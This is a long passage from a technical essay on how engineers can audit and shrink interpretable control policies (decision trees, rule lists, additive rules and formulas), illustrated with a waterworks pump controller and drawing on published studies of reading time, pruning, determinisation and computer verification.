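A University of Queensland (2005) press release about the study quotes a warning that overloaded workers may fall back on a simplified version of a task and make the wrong decision. The risk is greatest under time pressure or when unusual combinations of circumstances are likely. An operator facing two controllers might, for example, blame whichever one acted last.

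### Practice, grouping, software and fatigue

All these estimates use reading speeds from people who had never seen the trees. Practice should help, but general experience with trees doesn't seem to save much time. The experts in the animal survey took a median of 13 seconds per leaf, and at that speed 1,024 leaves still take 3.7 hours. Knowing one policy well might save more time, but only until the engineers retrain it.

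Grouping branches under names such as "overnight filling" could make a large tree easier to navigate. With 1,024 leaves in 32 groups of 32, an engineer with a question about only one group could read 32 names and 32 leaves instead of the whole tree. To make a statement about the whole policy, the engineer would still have to open every group. The names also take time to process. In Lage and colleagues' experiment, each new concept added about six seconds to the response time.

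It's also unclear how much grouping helps people remember a policy. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes two studies by Chen and Cowan on lists of words. People who were prevented from silently rehearsing the words recalled about three groups, whether a group was a single word or a well-learned pair. When rehearsal was allowed and scoring was strict, the limit was about eight words, paired or not. An operator who has to remember the exact tests on a path may therefore gain less from grouping than one who only needs the general plan.

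Software that highlights the active path removes most of the work of finding it. Al-Tamari and Kadour built a live display that shows the simulated pole next to the if-then path that produced the current force. With this display, the rest of the tree could grow without slowing an operator who traces one decision. But it doesn't help an engineer check the leaves that the plant hasn't reached, which most need checking before the controller goes into service.

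Fatigue makes the audit harder, and nobody in these experiments read for close to five hours. Narayanan and colleagues gave each participant only 10 to 12 questions. The animal survey had 98, and a quarter of the respondents stopped before the end. An engineer could spread 1,024 leaves over a working week at an hour a day, but each session would still cover about 200 leaves, twice the length of the animal survey. A team could test whether attention lasts by planting a few known faults among the leaves late in a session and counting how many the engineer catches.

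## Overlapping rules and long formulas

An engineer can check the leaves of a tree one at a time because every state reaches exactly one leaf, and the path to that leaf lists all the conditions for reaching it, though some may be redundant. Rules and formulas do not always have these properties, so a policy with 40 rules can be much harder to audit than a tree with 40 leaves.

### Hidden conditions in rule lists

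The third rule in the pump's list turns the pump off if the tank is at least 95% full, but only when the price is €100 or less, because the first two rules cover all higher prices. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, notes more generally that the meaning of each rule in a list depends on all the earlier rules having failed to match.

This is easy to work out with four rules, but rule 40 has the unstated condition that rules 1 to 39 all failed. A rule with two conditions can fail in two ways. For example, the pump's first rule fails if the price is €100 or less, or if the pressure is 3 bar or more. If all 39 earlier rules have two conditions, up to 2^39, or about 550 billion, combinations of failed conditions lead to rule 40. Many would be impossible or equivalent, but the rest would still be too many to write out.

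Someone tracing one decision knows the state and can go down the list. Narayanan et al. and Lage et al. found that each extra line took people between one and nearly four seconds. At those speeds, reaching rule 40 would take between 40 seconds and two and a half minutes, and an operator with one minute could get through roughly 15 to 60 rules. These estimates are extrapolations from rule sets with at most ten lines. A balanced tree with 40 leaves needs at most six tests, or about 27 seconds at the speed estimated for the animal trees.

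The hidden conditions cause the most trouble when operators check the whole policy. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) leaves rule lists out of its analysis because they are intrinsically difficult to explain. It cites earlier work showing that it is NP-hard to find a set of reasons that is sufficient for a rule list's output and contains no unnecessary ones.

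The order of the rules also affects what an edit does. Moving the pump's third rule to the top repairs the fault from the first section, because the pump then stays off whenever the tank is full. But suppose the engineer also wants the pump to stay off above €200, even at low pressure, and adds a rule for this just before the final "otherwise, pump on". The new rule never applies, because any price above €200 is also above €100 and one of the two price rules always matches first. At €250 and 2.5 bar with a half-empty tank, the pump still runs.

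Engineers who manage firewalls, which control the traffic into a network, call this problem *shadowing*. *Misconfiguration Management of Network Security Components* (2019) defines a shadowed rule as one that never applies because higher-priority rules already match everything it could match.

Firewalls also provide some evidence on how professionals cope with long lists. Wool (2009), in *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited*, examined 84 configurations that companies were using between 2003 and 2005. The 54 from one manufacturer had a median of 79 rules and a maximum of 617, far more than the 20 in the longest list from the reading experiments. More complex configurations tended to contain more errors, but this could be because a longer list has more places for an error, rather than because of hidden conditions. The sample may also lean towards badly kept firewalls, since the companies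 had bought auditing software, some of them because they already found their rules too complex to manage.

Short lists can be enough for simple control tasks. In *BASIL*, Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025) evolved rule lists for three standard test problems, including balancing a pole, and reported performance similar to that of neural controllers. Their method lets the designer fix the number of rules and penalises every condition. It also ends each list with a fallback action for states that no rule matches. This action is usually cautious, which is sensible because the fallback has more hidden conditions than any other line.

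### Rules that disagree

Because the rules in a rule set have no order, they have no hidden conditions, but they can contradict each other. The pump's three rules can't, because they all turn the pump on. But suppose the engineer adds "pump off if the tank is at least 95% full". When the price is €120, the pressure is 2.5 bar and the tank is 97% full, both this rule and "pump on if the price is above €100 and the pressure is below 3 bar" match. A reader who looks at only one of these rules could be wrong about what the pump will do.

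Siala and colleagues use the term *negative overlap* for when two rules with different outputs can match the same input. If a rule has no negative overlap with any other rule, its conditions are enough to explain the output whenever the rule matches. If the rule set also contains no redundant conditions, the explanation is as short as it can be. Paths in a decision tree never overlap.

They then looked for overlap in rule sets that two existing programs had learned from public data. In the sets from Orange, which had 175 rules on average, about half of all pairs of rules with different outputs overlapped. In the sets from Boomer, which had 97 rules on average, 99% of such pairs did. Boomer is an extreme case because it deliberately combines many overlapping rules to improve accuracy. They counted any overlap that was logically possible, however rare, and excluded only obvious contradictions,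 such as a length that is both 17 and above 30. Physical limits in a plant might rule out many of these overlaps, but a learned rule set could still contain conflicts.

Finding conflicts means checking pairs of rules that call for different actions, as with two controllers on one plant. If 175 rules are divided as evenly as possible between two actions, there are 7,656 such pairs. Checking them would take about 38 hours at 17.8 seconds per pair, the rate extrapolated from the animal trees.

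Showing operators one rule at a time doesn't solve the problem. Siala and colleagues also tested Anchors, a program that gives a rule to explain a single decision by any model. For a neural network that predicts whether people have a high income, Anchors produced 597 rules, and 3,212 pairs of them could match the same person while giving different answers. An operator who collected such explanations over several months would be learning rules that contradict each other.

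Redundant rules cause trouble too, mainly during editing. The last rule in the original pump set starts the pump if the pressure is below 3 bar and the tank is less than 95% full, but it never changes the action. The engineer might delete the rule that mentions high prices, intending to stop pumping at those prices. At €120 and 2.5 bar with a half-empty tank, the pump would still start, because the last rule is no longer redundant and starts it. Siala and colleagues found at least one redundant rule in 16 of Orange's 127 rule sets and 42 of Boomer's 180.

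A rule set is sometimes clearly better than a tree. Suppose the pump must stop if any of five faults occurs, and each fault takes two signals to confirm, such as a hot motor and strong vibration. A rule set needs five rules with two conditions each. A tree that tests for the faults one after another needs 62 tests, because each fault can be ruled out on two branches, and all the remaining tests must be repeated on both. Chiu (2025) argues for rule sets on similar grounds in *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*. These five rules can't conflict, because they all stop the pump, and any one that is met is enough to explain why it stopped. But to explain why the pump kept running, the reader has to check that none of the five was met.

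### Rules that add up

Some models settle disagreements by giving each rule a number of points and adding up the points of all the rules that match. Here is a pump policy of this kind, which starts from 1 point and runs the pump if the total is above 0:

- Tank at least 95% full: −4
- Price above €100: −2
- Pressure below 3 bar: +4
- Pressure below 2.8 bar: −1

At €120 and 2.5 bar with the tank 60% full, the total is 1 − 2 + 4 − 1 = 2, so the pump runs. The last rule, combined with the one above it, reduces the effect of very low pressure from 4 points to 3. An engineer might mistake it for an error, since very low pressure is a reason to pump, and delete it. That would change the action in a case she might not check. At €90 and 2.5 bar with the tank 97% full, the total would rise from 0 to 1, and the pump, which used to stay off, would run with the tank nearly full.

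Krishnamoorthy found the same patterns in three methods that add up rules. RuleFit extracts rules from a collection of trees and gives each one a weight, FIGS adds the outputs of several trees that it grows together, and SIRUS keeps the rules that appear most often in a large collection of trees. In data on crabs, two RuleFit rules with almost identical conditions each matched 38 training cases and had 36 of them in common, but one rule's weight was −1.23 and the other's was +0.17. Seven rules about the same two variables formed ten nested pairs, in which one rule matches only cases that the other also matches. In data on hepatitis, two FIGS trees pushed the predictions for nearly the same group of patients in opposite directions. A SIRUS rule contributes one value when it matches and another when it doesn't, so all ten rules affect every prediction.

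These examples come from five datasets and don't show how common such conflicts are. They also support the case for Krishnamoorthy's own method, which prevents two trees from using the same variable. The condition counts are more informative. Across twelve datasets, RuleFit models contained an average of 78 conditions, and working out a single prediction also meant checking an average of 78. Tracing one decision therefore took as much reading as the whole model, whereas a tree lets the reader skip most of its branches.

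Krishnamoorthy judges that a person can read a model with 75 conditions in full but needs software for one with 1,247. Krishnamoorthy did not test this with readers and calls for studies with experts. At 4.5 seconds per condition, an operator would need almost six minutes to work through 78 conditions, so additive rules look like a poor choice for tracing decisions under time pressure, even at sizes an engineer could comfortably read.

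### How long a formula is

Researchers usually measure a formula by counting its variables, constants and operators as often as they occur, and call each of these a *node*. The pump formula from the first section,

*u* = *c* · *p* + (1 − *c*) · (1 − *f*),

has four variables, two constants and five operators, so 11 nodes.

Not all nodes are equally hard to read. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected answers from 334 people about random formulas. Some questions asked for a formula's output and others about its behaviour, such as whether it could become negative. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by people's confidence and fitted the resulting score, in per cent:

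score = 79.1 − 0.2 × nodes − 0.5 × operators − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operators − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operators.

Non-arithmetic operators include sines and square roots. Adding another variable with a plus sign lowers the score by 0.9 points, while taking the sine of an expression lowers it by 4.1, or by 8.6 if the expression is itself a square root. *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data* (2012) reports a similar pattern. People rated long and nested expressions as harder to interpret, and those made of a few compact blocks as easier.

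The pump formula would score about 74. The fit explains only about half of the variation in the scores, and it covers small formulas. Virgolin and colleagues also limited their own search program to formulas of at most 100 nodes because they considered larger ones definitely uninterpretable, but they didn't test that limit.

### Smooth response and visible direction

Formulas do have an important advantage when the action is a quantity. Suppose the waterworks replaces its pump with one that can run at any speed, from 0 (off) to 1 (full speed), and sets the speed by

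*v* = 1.6 − *t* − 0.005*e*,

where *t* is how full the tank is, from 0 to 1, and *e* is the price in euros per MWh. This takes seven nodes. A tree could copy this response only in steps, and would need many leaves to keep the steps small.

It is also easy to see that a fuller tank or a higher price always slows the pump down. This can make even a check of the whole policy easy. To confirm that the pump never exceeds half speed when the tank is at least 80% full, an engineer only has to check the worst case, a tank at exactly 80% and the lowest possible price. If the price never falls below €60, the speed in that case is 1.6 − 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the pump stays within the limit.

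Now suppose training adds one more term:

*v* = 1.6 − *t* − 0.005*e* + 0.01(1 − *t*)(*e* − 80).

The formula has grown to 17 nodes, and −0.005*e* alone no longer shows how the price affects the pump. With the tank 80% full, raising the price from €80 to €120 lowers the speed from 0.40 to 0.28. With the tank 30% full, the same rise increases the speed from 0.90 to 0.98, because the new term outweighs the old one whenever the tank is less than half full. An engineer who wants the pump to ignore the price can't just delete −0.005*e*, because the price also appears in the other term, and changing any one term can alter the action for any input.

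### Formulas that control something

A limited search found no source that reports both the length and the score of a formula policy. *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a formula, learned from a neural controller, that scored 3,250 points in the video game Adventure Island 3, compared with the neural controller's 3,000. Separate software detects the objects on the screen and feeds them to the formula, so reading the formula explains only part of the system. Harder games led to more complex formulas.

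*Efficient Policy Learning with Hybrid Evaluation-Based Genetic Programming* (2026) reports that most of its evolved formulas for scheduling observation satellites had 20 to 60 nodes. It adds that such formulas can contain useless parts such as *X* − *X*, so some of that length may be avoidable. If the formulas used only ordinary arithmetic, Virgolin and colleagues' equation would give them scores from about 70 at 20 nodes to about 52 at 60, though the longer ones are probably outside the range it was fitted to. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) describes policies written as short programs, with fewer than ten adjustable numbers for every task except controlling a four-legged robot.

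A short formula with a good average score can still fail badly. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) distilled neural controllers for a pendulum and a swinging pole into formulas, then adjusted the constants to improve the reward. The formulas matched the networks' average performance, but had more starting states from which the controller kept failing for a long time, in some cases forever. They proved by computer that these failures were not rounding errors. Such failures show only over many steps, so a person could understand every term in a formula and still miss them.

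### What people could read in a formula

The most direct comparison of formulas with simpler rules comes from finance. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) started with a formula that predicts loan defaults by multiplying 42 variables, each raised to its own power. They removed the variables with the weakest effects, leaving seven in the version they showed to people, and then simplified the result in three ways. A *directional rule* keeps only whether each variable raises or lowers the risk. A *scorecard* gives points for yes-or-no conditions, and a *tally* counts how many of the conditions hold. They did the same for a fraud-detection formula, which ended up with four variables.

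| Form | Loan default | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.886 | 0.647 |
| Pruned formula | 0.885 | 0.647 |
| Directional rule | 0.642 | 0.639 |
| Scorecard | 0.329 | 0.333 |
| Tally | 0.300 | 0.291 |

The numbers measure how well each version picks out the rare bad cases, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.1. Removing 35 variables lowered performance by almost nothing, but turning measurements into yes-or-no conditions cut it by more than half. The researchers set most of the cut-offs for these conditions at the median without trying to optimise them, so a better scorecard may well be possible.

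Thirty-six people then assessed the four shorter versions. When asked how a given condition affected the prediction, they were right 92% to 100% of the time with every version, including the formula, but they rated all three simplified rules as easier to understand than the formula. When asked what they would use in practice, the 14 people with a background in finance or risk chose the directional rule in 57% of cases and the point-based versions in 29%. The 20 AI researchers chose the point-based versions in 72% of cases and the directional rule in 18%. Both groups seldom chose the formula. The groups were small and were not told how accurate each version was, but the difference suggests that an AI researcher choosing a format for plant operators could easily choose the wrong one.

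The high comprehension scores apply to an easy question about a favourable kind of formula. In a single product of powers, each variable appears once and its exponent shows the direction of its effect, so nothing can cancel as it did in the pump example. The participants didn't have to calculate an output or check whether a statement held in all cases, and they never saw the version with 42 variables.

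The evidence suggests that most people can read the direction of an effect from a formula that multiplies four to seven variables. The studies don't show how many variables would be too many, and they provide little evidence about sums in which the same variable appears several times. For those sums, how often a variable appears is probably a better warning sign than the total number of nodes, but none of these studies tested this separately.

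## Methods for shrinking a policy

When a policy is too large to read, engineers can try to shrink it before the audit. They could instead train a small tree directly, but it often performs worse than a tree distilled from a good teacher policy. The methods below start from a finished policy. Their developers measured size and performance but reported no tests of whether people audit the smaller versions better.

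### Pruning by visits

Ringer and Tokic start with a tree distilled from a neural controller and a simulator to run it in. One saving costs nothing: where a test leads to two leaves with the same action, a single leaf can replace all three. Their main method then removes branches that the controller seldom uses:

1. Run the tree and count the visits to each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
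3. Run the smaller tree and measure its average reward.
4. Keep the cut if the reward has fallen by no more than a set amount since the last accepted version and is still above an overall minimum. Otherwise, split the batch in half and try each half.
5. Merge leaves where possible, count the visits again and continue until no further cut passes.

The method produces a smaller tree and a record of every accepted cut. In most of the tasks tested, it worked better than cutting the tree off at a fixed depth or turning nearly uniform branches into leaves.

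On some tasks, distillation had already lowered scores sharply before pruning began, and pruning is unlikely to recover the loss. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the network scored 8,898 and its student tree 5,023. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, the scores were 3,917 and 1,815. Ringer and Tokic think the limit of 1,024 leaves probably caused the drop.

The student did better on LunarLanderContinuous, where the controller lands a simulated spacecraft by adjusting its thrust. These are some of the steps as the tree shrank:

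| Leaves | Average reward | Spread | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 121 | 136.8 | ± 157.8 | 51.9% |
| 32 | 206.4 | ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 | ± 157.2 | 63.9% |

At 17.8 seconds per leaf, an engineer could visit all 32 leaves in under ten minutes, compared with five hours for 1,024. But scores fall unevenly as the tree shrinks. The tree with 32 leaves scored much better than the one with 126, and removing one more leaf lowered the score by over 14 percentage points. Scores also vary widely, so part of the good result at 32 leaves may be luck. An engineer who picks the best-scoring tree from a series like this should test it again on new runs.

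### Keeping one allowed action

A *permissive* controller lists every allowed action for each state, and determinisation keeps only one of them. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) determinises the controller while building the tree. The controllers it used came from programs that compute safe actions from a mathematical model of the system, not from neural networks.

One of them heats a building with ten rooms and two heaters. It covers 26,244 states, with two allowed actions per state on average. A tree that keeps all the allowed actions has 8,648 tests. Choosing one action per state beforehand still leaves 2,703 tests, but the new method needs only three. At each node, it works as follows:

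1. Count how many of the node's states allow each action.
2. Give each state whichever of its allowed actions has the highest count.
3. If all the states now have the same action, make a leaf. Otherwise, find the test that best separates the actions.
4. Split the states with that test and start again in each half, with all the allowed actions back in play.

The final tree compares the temperatures of two rooms with a threshold of 20.625 degrees. It amounts to two thermostats, one for each heater, so the building needs temperature sensors in two rooms instead of ten. It also keeps a safe action for every state in the original table, including rare ones.

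How the program chooses among the allowed actions greatly affects the tree's size. When Ashok and colleagues chose at random, the heating tree grew to 42,155 nodes, counting tests and leaves, while the tree with all the allowed actions had 17,297. An arbitrary choice in each state creates differences that the tree has to reproduce, as with the teacher in the first grid example that broke ties by going left.

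The method doesn't help when each state has only one allowed action. Two of the ten controllers were like this, including one for an aircraft whose tree had 456,929 leaves. A tree can also stay large when states allow several actions, as with the controller for a truck with a trailer, whose tree still had 21,598 leaves. A distilled neural controller usually provides one action per state, so an engineer would first have to work out which other actions are acceptable. The teacher's reward estimates, which VIPER uses as weights, might help with this, but they can't prove that an action is safe.

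Determinisation can also remove good behaviour. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) describes a cruise controller that should avoid hitting the car in front while staying fairly close to it. The tree with all the allowed actions has 987 nodes, 494 of them leaves. Determinisation reduces it to three nodes, a single test with two leaves, but this version only slows the car down until it reaches its minimum speed. It is safe but does not keep up with the car in front.

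Determinisation can also prevent a controller from reaching a goal it must eventually achieve. Suppose a tank must be filled at some point, and waiting is allowed in every state because the pump can always start later. If determinisation keeps only "wait" in every state, the tank never fills. Ashok and colleagues suggest preventing this by allowing only actions that make progress towards the goal. The smaller tree also no longer shows an operator which other actions would have been safe when she wants to override the controller.

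Faults can be easier to see in a small tree than in a large one. When Ashok and colleagues looked at a very small tree for the cruise controller, they noticed that the car slowed down when the car in front was far away. This led them to a bug in the model, which didn't describe the behaviour they intended. A proof that the controller is safe in the model could not have found this bug, because such a proof starts from the assumption that the model is correct. This is only an anecdote from the tool's developers, but it involves the kind of open-ended search that people found hardest in the animal survey. An odd action in a determinised tree isn't always a bug, though, because several actions may have been allowed and the tree keeps only one of them.

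### Tests supplied by an expert

*dtControl 2.0* also lets an expert suggest tests. The expert enters a formula, possibly with some numbers left open, and the program fills in the numbers and reports how well each test separates the actions. With tests based on the physics of braking, the cruise controller's tree has 11 nodes (five tests and six leaves) and keeps every allowed action.

The first test is whether it is safe to accelerate. It assumes the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the controlled car speeds up for one time step and then brakes too. Suppose the gap is 60 metres, the controlled car is moving at 10 metres per second and the car in front at 8. A time step lasts one second, and either car can change its speed by 2 metres per second each second. The lowest speed in the model is −6 metres per second, which means reversing.

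After one second, the gap is 56 metres, the controlled car's velocity is 12 m/s and the front car's is 6 m/s. The front car then takes six seconds to reach −6 m/s, and the gap shrinks by 36 metres to 20. The controlled car needs another three seconds to reach the same velocity, which leaves a gap of 11 metres. If the minimum safe gap is 5 metres, the answer is yes.

Some of the complexity has moved from the tree into the definition of the test. How much this matters depends on the audit. An operator who traces a decision on a screen can read "not safe to accelerate", which is a good reason if the formula is right. Predicting the action by hand takes more work than it would with an ordinary test, and finding the smallest change that would alter the action means considering the gap and both speeds together. The engineer who checks the whole policy gains most, because she can check one formula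 against familiar physics instead of reading 494 leaves, though an error in that formula would affect every leaf below the test.

Programs can also find compact tests without an expert. These are usually oblique splits, which can be hard to interpret when they combine many variables, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) notes. Counting the numbers in a tree's tests is one way to check whether it has become simpler. In the first *dtControl* experiments, oblique splits cut the heating tree from 8,649 leaves to 67 without removing any allowed actions. The smaller tree's 66 tests each contain at most ten weights and a threshold, for a total of at most 726 numbers, compared with 8,648 thresholds before.

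The cruise controller's tree shrank only from 494 leaves to 392, and it may be more complicated than the original if we count the numbers in its tests. With three variables, each of the smaller tree's 391 tests can contain up to four numbers, for a total of up to 1,564, compared with 493 thresholds in the original.

### Shared branches

Trees often repeat tests on different branches, which is why the earlier tree for five pump faults, each confirmed by two signals, needed 62 tests. If both ways of ruling out a fault lead to the same next test, ten tests are enough.

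*Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2025) describes a program for shrinking a finished decision tree. The program puts the tree's tests in a fixed order and merges identical parts. It then tries other orders and removes impossible paths, such as one that requires a temperature above 20 degrees and also at most 19. Finally, it merges parts that differ only for states missing from the controller's table.

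Converting the 25 controllers from decision trees to decision diagrams made eight smaller, left eight the same size and made nine larger, one of them by 46%. Diagrams can grow because their fixed test order can force them to repeat tests that a tree could arrange more efficiently. The diagrams were 16% smaller on average (geometric mean), but the saving would have been only about 4% without the heating controller, which shrank from 8,648 tests to 344 with all its allowed actions intact.

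The diagrams preserve the controller's behaviour for every state in its table. The action may change in other states, so an auditor has to be sure that the table includes every state the plant can reach.

Merging can also make a diagram harder to read backwards. In the heating controller's diagram, 211 of the 344 tests have more than one route leading to them. In the example with five faults, 32 routes lead to the single leaf that keeps the pump running. An operator can still trace a decision from the top, but an engineer who starts from an action can no longer find all its conditions on one path. Chakraborty and colleagues compare merging to removing duplicate code from software, which suggests merging should help readers, but they didn't test whether it does.

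### Limiting the loss

Instead of testing a smaller tree on sample runs, a program can calculate how much worse it is. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, do this for systems with a finite number of states and known probabilities of moving between them. The user supplies a model, a goal and a tolerance ε. If *V* is the best possible probability of reaching the goal from the starting state, and *V*ₜ is the tree's probability, the program guarantees that

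|*V*ₜ − *V*| ≤ ε.

The method first calculates the best achievable value, *V*, and finds actions that achieve it. It then drops states in which the choice of action makes little or no difference to the goal, and fits a tree to the rest. Finally, it tries replacing tests near the bottom of the tree with leaves, recalculates the tree's value, *V*ₜ, for each possible cut, and makes the cut that loses the least value, as long as the total loss stays within the limit ε.

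In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of sending it sliding south. The complete tree has 33 nodes. Leaving out irrelevant states reduces it to 21 without loss. With ε set to 0.001, five nodes are enough, and the robot goes up to the top edge, then right, then down. This route is slightly riskier than the best one because the robot could slide repeatedly and hit an obstacle.

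Kinská and colleagues ran the tool on 38 test problems and counted the trees with at most 15 nodes, a size they call explainable. This is another limit that nobody derived from tests with readers. Fifteen trees met it with no loss allowed, 28 with a tolerance of one in a million and 30 with a tolerance of one in 100. At the largest tolerance, 18 trees shrank to a single node.

One of those single-node trees replaced a tree of 171,373 nodes for a system in which five computer processes compete for a shared resource. The goal was for one process to reach a particular stage. Every choice would eventually lead there, so almost all of the original tree was unnecessary.

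However, in states that the smaller tree doesn't cover, the controller picks an available action at random. This can be acceptable if the stated goal includes everything that matters. But at a waterworks whose only stated goal is to keep the tank from emptying, a pump could switch on and off at random whenever the tank is fairly full, and wear out. The method also needs a model of the plant with realistic probabilities, and the three cases that Kinská and colleagues describe in detail are all computing protocols.

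### Rare branches that matter

Determinisation keeps an allowed action for every state in the table, but pruning by visits can leave some states without one. A guarantee that covers only the result from the starting state does not prevent this. Such gaps are a serious problem for infrastructure, because emergencies are rare and the branches that handle them are often the ones an auditor most needs to read.

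Suppose the waterworks controller makes a decision every ten minutes, or 1,008 times a week, and earns one point each time. One branch handles a burst main, which happens in one week out of 1,000, or about once every 19 years. Without that branch, a burst cuts off the town's supply and the controller loses 20,000 points. Deleting the branch lowers the average reward by 20 points a week, or about 2%. If the engineers accept cuts that lower the reward by up to 5%, they would accept this one even if they measured the average perfectly.

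Now suppose that losing the supply lowers the score by 100,000 points. The average loss is then 100 points a week, or about 10%, so the check should reject the cut. But it can do so only if a burst happens during testing. The chance of seeing no burst in 100 simulated weeks is 0.999^100, or about 90%, and deleting the branch would then appear not to lower the score. The engineers would need to simulate about 3,000 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one burst. Over 20 years of operation, the chance of at least one burst is about 65%.

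Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, so they check the reward after each cut. This check can protect a branch whose removal noticeably lowers the average reward, but it could easily miss this one.

Failures in trained controllers can be much rarer than one in 1,000. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, and it failed about once in 110,000 runs. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives a robot's failure rate as 3.6 in 10,000, or about one in 2,800 runs.

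The tolerance in *dtControl 2+ε* has a similar but more visible weakness. If the goal is to get through the week without losing the supply, deleting the burst-main branch lowers the probability of success by 0.001. A tolerance of 0.01 would allow the program to delete ten such branches, each for a different emergency. A tolerance of 0.0001 would prevent even one such deletion. The program calculates the loss from the model, so a burst doesn't have to occur in a test. But the model has to include the burst with a realistic probability, and the engineer has to set the tolerance below the probability of the rarest emergency that the tree must handle.

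Engineers can reduce the risk by choosing the training and test states deliberately. Dmitruka and Freivalds left quiet periods out of their tree's training data, but most of the remaining samples still ended at one leaf, so an unusual kind of emergency could still be rare. A stricter approach would be to list emergencies and require the policy to pass each one separately after every cut, though this protects only against the emergencies on the list.

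Another option is to rank branches by visits multiplied by what is at stake, much as VIPER does when selecting training examples. In the higher-stakes version of the example, the burst-main branch is worth 100 points a week. A routine leaf that the controller uses 50 times a week, with one point at stake each time, is worth 50. This ranking would therefore remove the routine leaf before the burst-main branch, which would go first if branches were ranked by visits alone. The method still requires some examples of bursts, or a good estimate of how often they happen.

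The record of accepted cuts could also help, because an auditor can use it to read the deleted branches. Pruning a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 removes 992, and reading them all would take almost five hours, which is most of the time that pruning was supposed to save. But the auditor could start with branches that respond to alarms or extreme measurements.

To find failures in fewer runs, Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict which starting conditions were likely to make the controller fail. It learned from earlier versions of the controller, which failed more often. For the humanoid, the search typically found a failure within 33 runs instead of 110,000. Heavily pruned trees might also help find failures in a lightly pruned one, but nobody in these studies tried this, and it would work only if the trees fail in similar ways.

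Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend additional protection outside the tree, such as hard limits on actions and a switch to cautious operation in unfamiliar states. The tree could then stay small because it would not have to handle every emergency. The auditor would also have to read those protections, since they would be part of the policy that runs the plant.

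## Checking a large tree by computer

A tree that keeps its emergency branches may still be too large to read, but a program can check it. Each leaf of a tree with axis-parallel splits covers a box of states, and testing whether two boxes overlap takes very little computation.

### One question for every leaf

The engineer first turns a safety statement into a description of what must never happen. For "the pump never runs when the tank is full", that is a tank at least 95% full with the pump on. The program then takes each leaf in turn:

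1. Skip the leaf if its action can't break the statement.
2. Otherwise, combine the tests on its path into a range for each variable.
3. Intersect those ranges with the forbidden ones.
4. If every variable still has a possible value, report the leaf and give an example state from the overlap.

For the original pump tree, the check looks like this:

| Leaf | Action | Region | Overlap with a full tank |
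|---|---|---|---|
| A | on | price above €100, pressure below 3 bar | the same region, with the tank at least 95% full |
| B | off | price above €100, pressure 3 bar or more | skipped |
| C | off | price €100 or less, tank at least 95% full | skipped |
| D | on | price €100 or less, tank below 95% | none |

The program reports leaf A and might give €120, 2.5 bar and a 97% full tank as the example. It finds this fault however rarely the plant's inputs reach the leaf.

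Checking one statement against a tree with 1,800 leaves and 50 variables takes at most 90,000 range comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. A person would need about nine hours to read those leaves, at the rate extrapolated from the animal trees. Oblique splits produce regions with slanted sides, so the program has to solve a small optimisation problem for each leaf, which is still practical.

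To check two controllers together, the program intersects every pair of leaves, one from each controller. At the waterworks, this would reveal the conflict between the pump and the valve to the lower reservoir. The same method finds conflicting rules in a rule set.

The engineer can also tell the program which states the plant can't reach. If the pipes make low pressure impossible when the tank is full, the program removes leaf A from the list. But if the engineer is wrong about the pipes, the program will leave out a real fault, so someone needs to audit these exclusions too.

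### How hard the questions are

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared kinds of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about them. Their models have yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. The pump policy fits this format if its inputs are whether the price is high, whether the pressure is low and whether the tank is full. On the evening from the first section, only the price input is "yes", and the pump is off. The three main questions are:

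- *Smallest change*: what is the smallest number of inputs that must flip to change the output? Here it is one, either the price or the pressure.
- *Smallest sufficient set*: what is the smallest set of inputs that, held at their current values, fixes the output whatever the other inputs do? Here it is the price and the pressure together.
- *Number of completions*: if some inputs are fixed, how many combinations of the others give "yes"? With the price high, the pressure and the tank have four combinations, and the pump runs in two of them.

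They also considered the simpler task of checking whether a given set is sufficient. The linear models in the table compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold.

| Question | Trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a sufficient set | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
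| Number of completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

In plain words:

- *Polynomial*: the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as its square.
- *NP-complete*: a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.
- *coNP-complete*: a counterexample is quick to check, but no known method quickly confirms in every case that there isn't one.
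- *Σ₂ᵖ-complete*: no known method would be quick in every case, even with a tool that solved NP-complete problems instantly.
- *#P-complete*: the task is to count all the solutions, which researchers believe is harder still.

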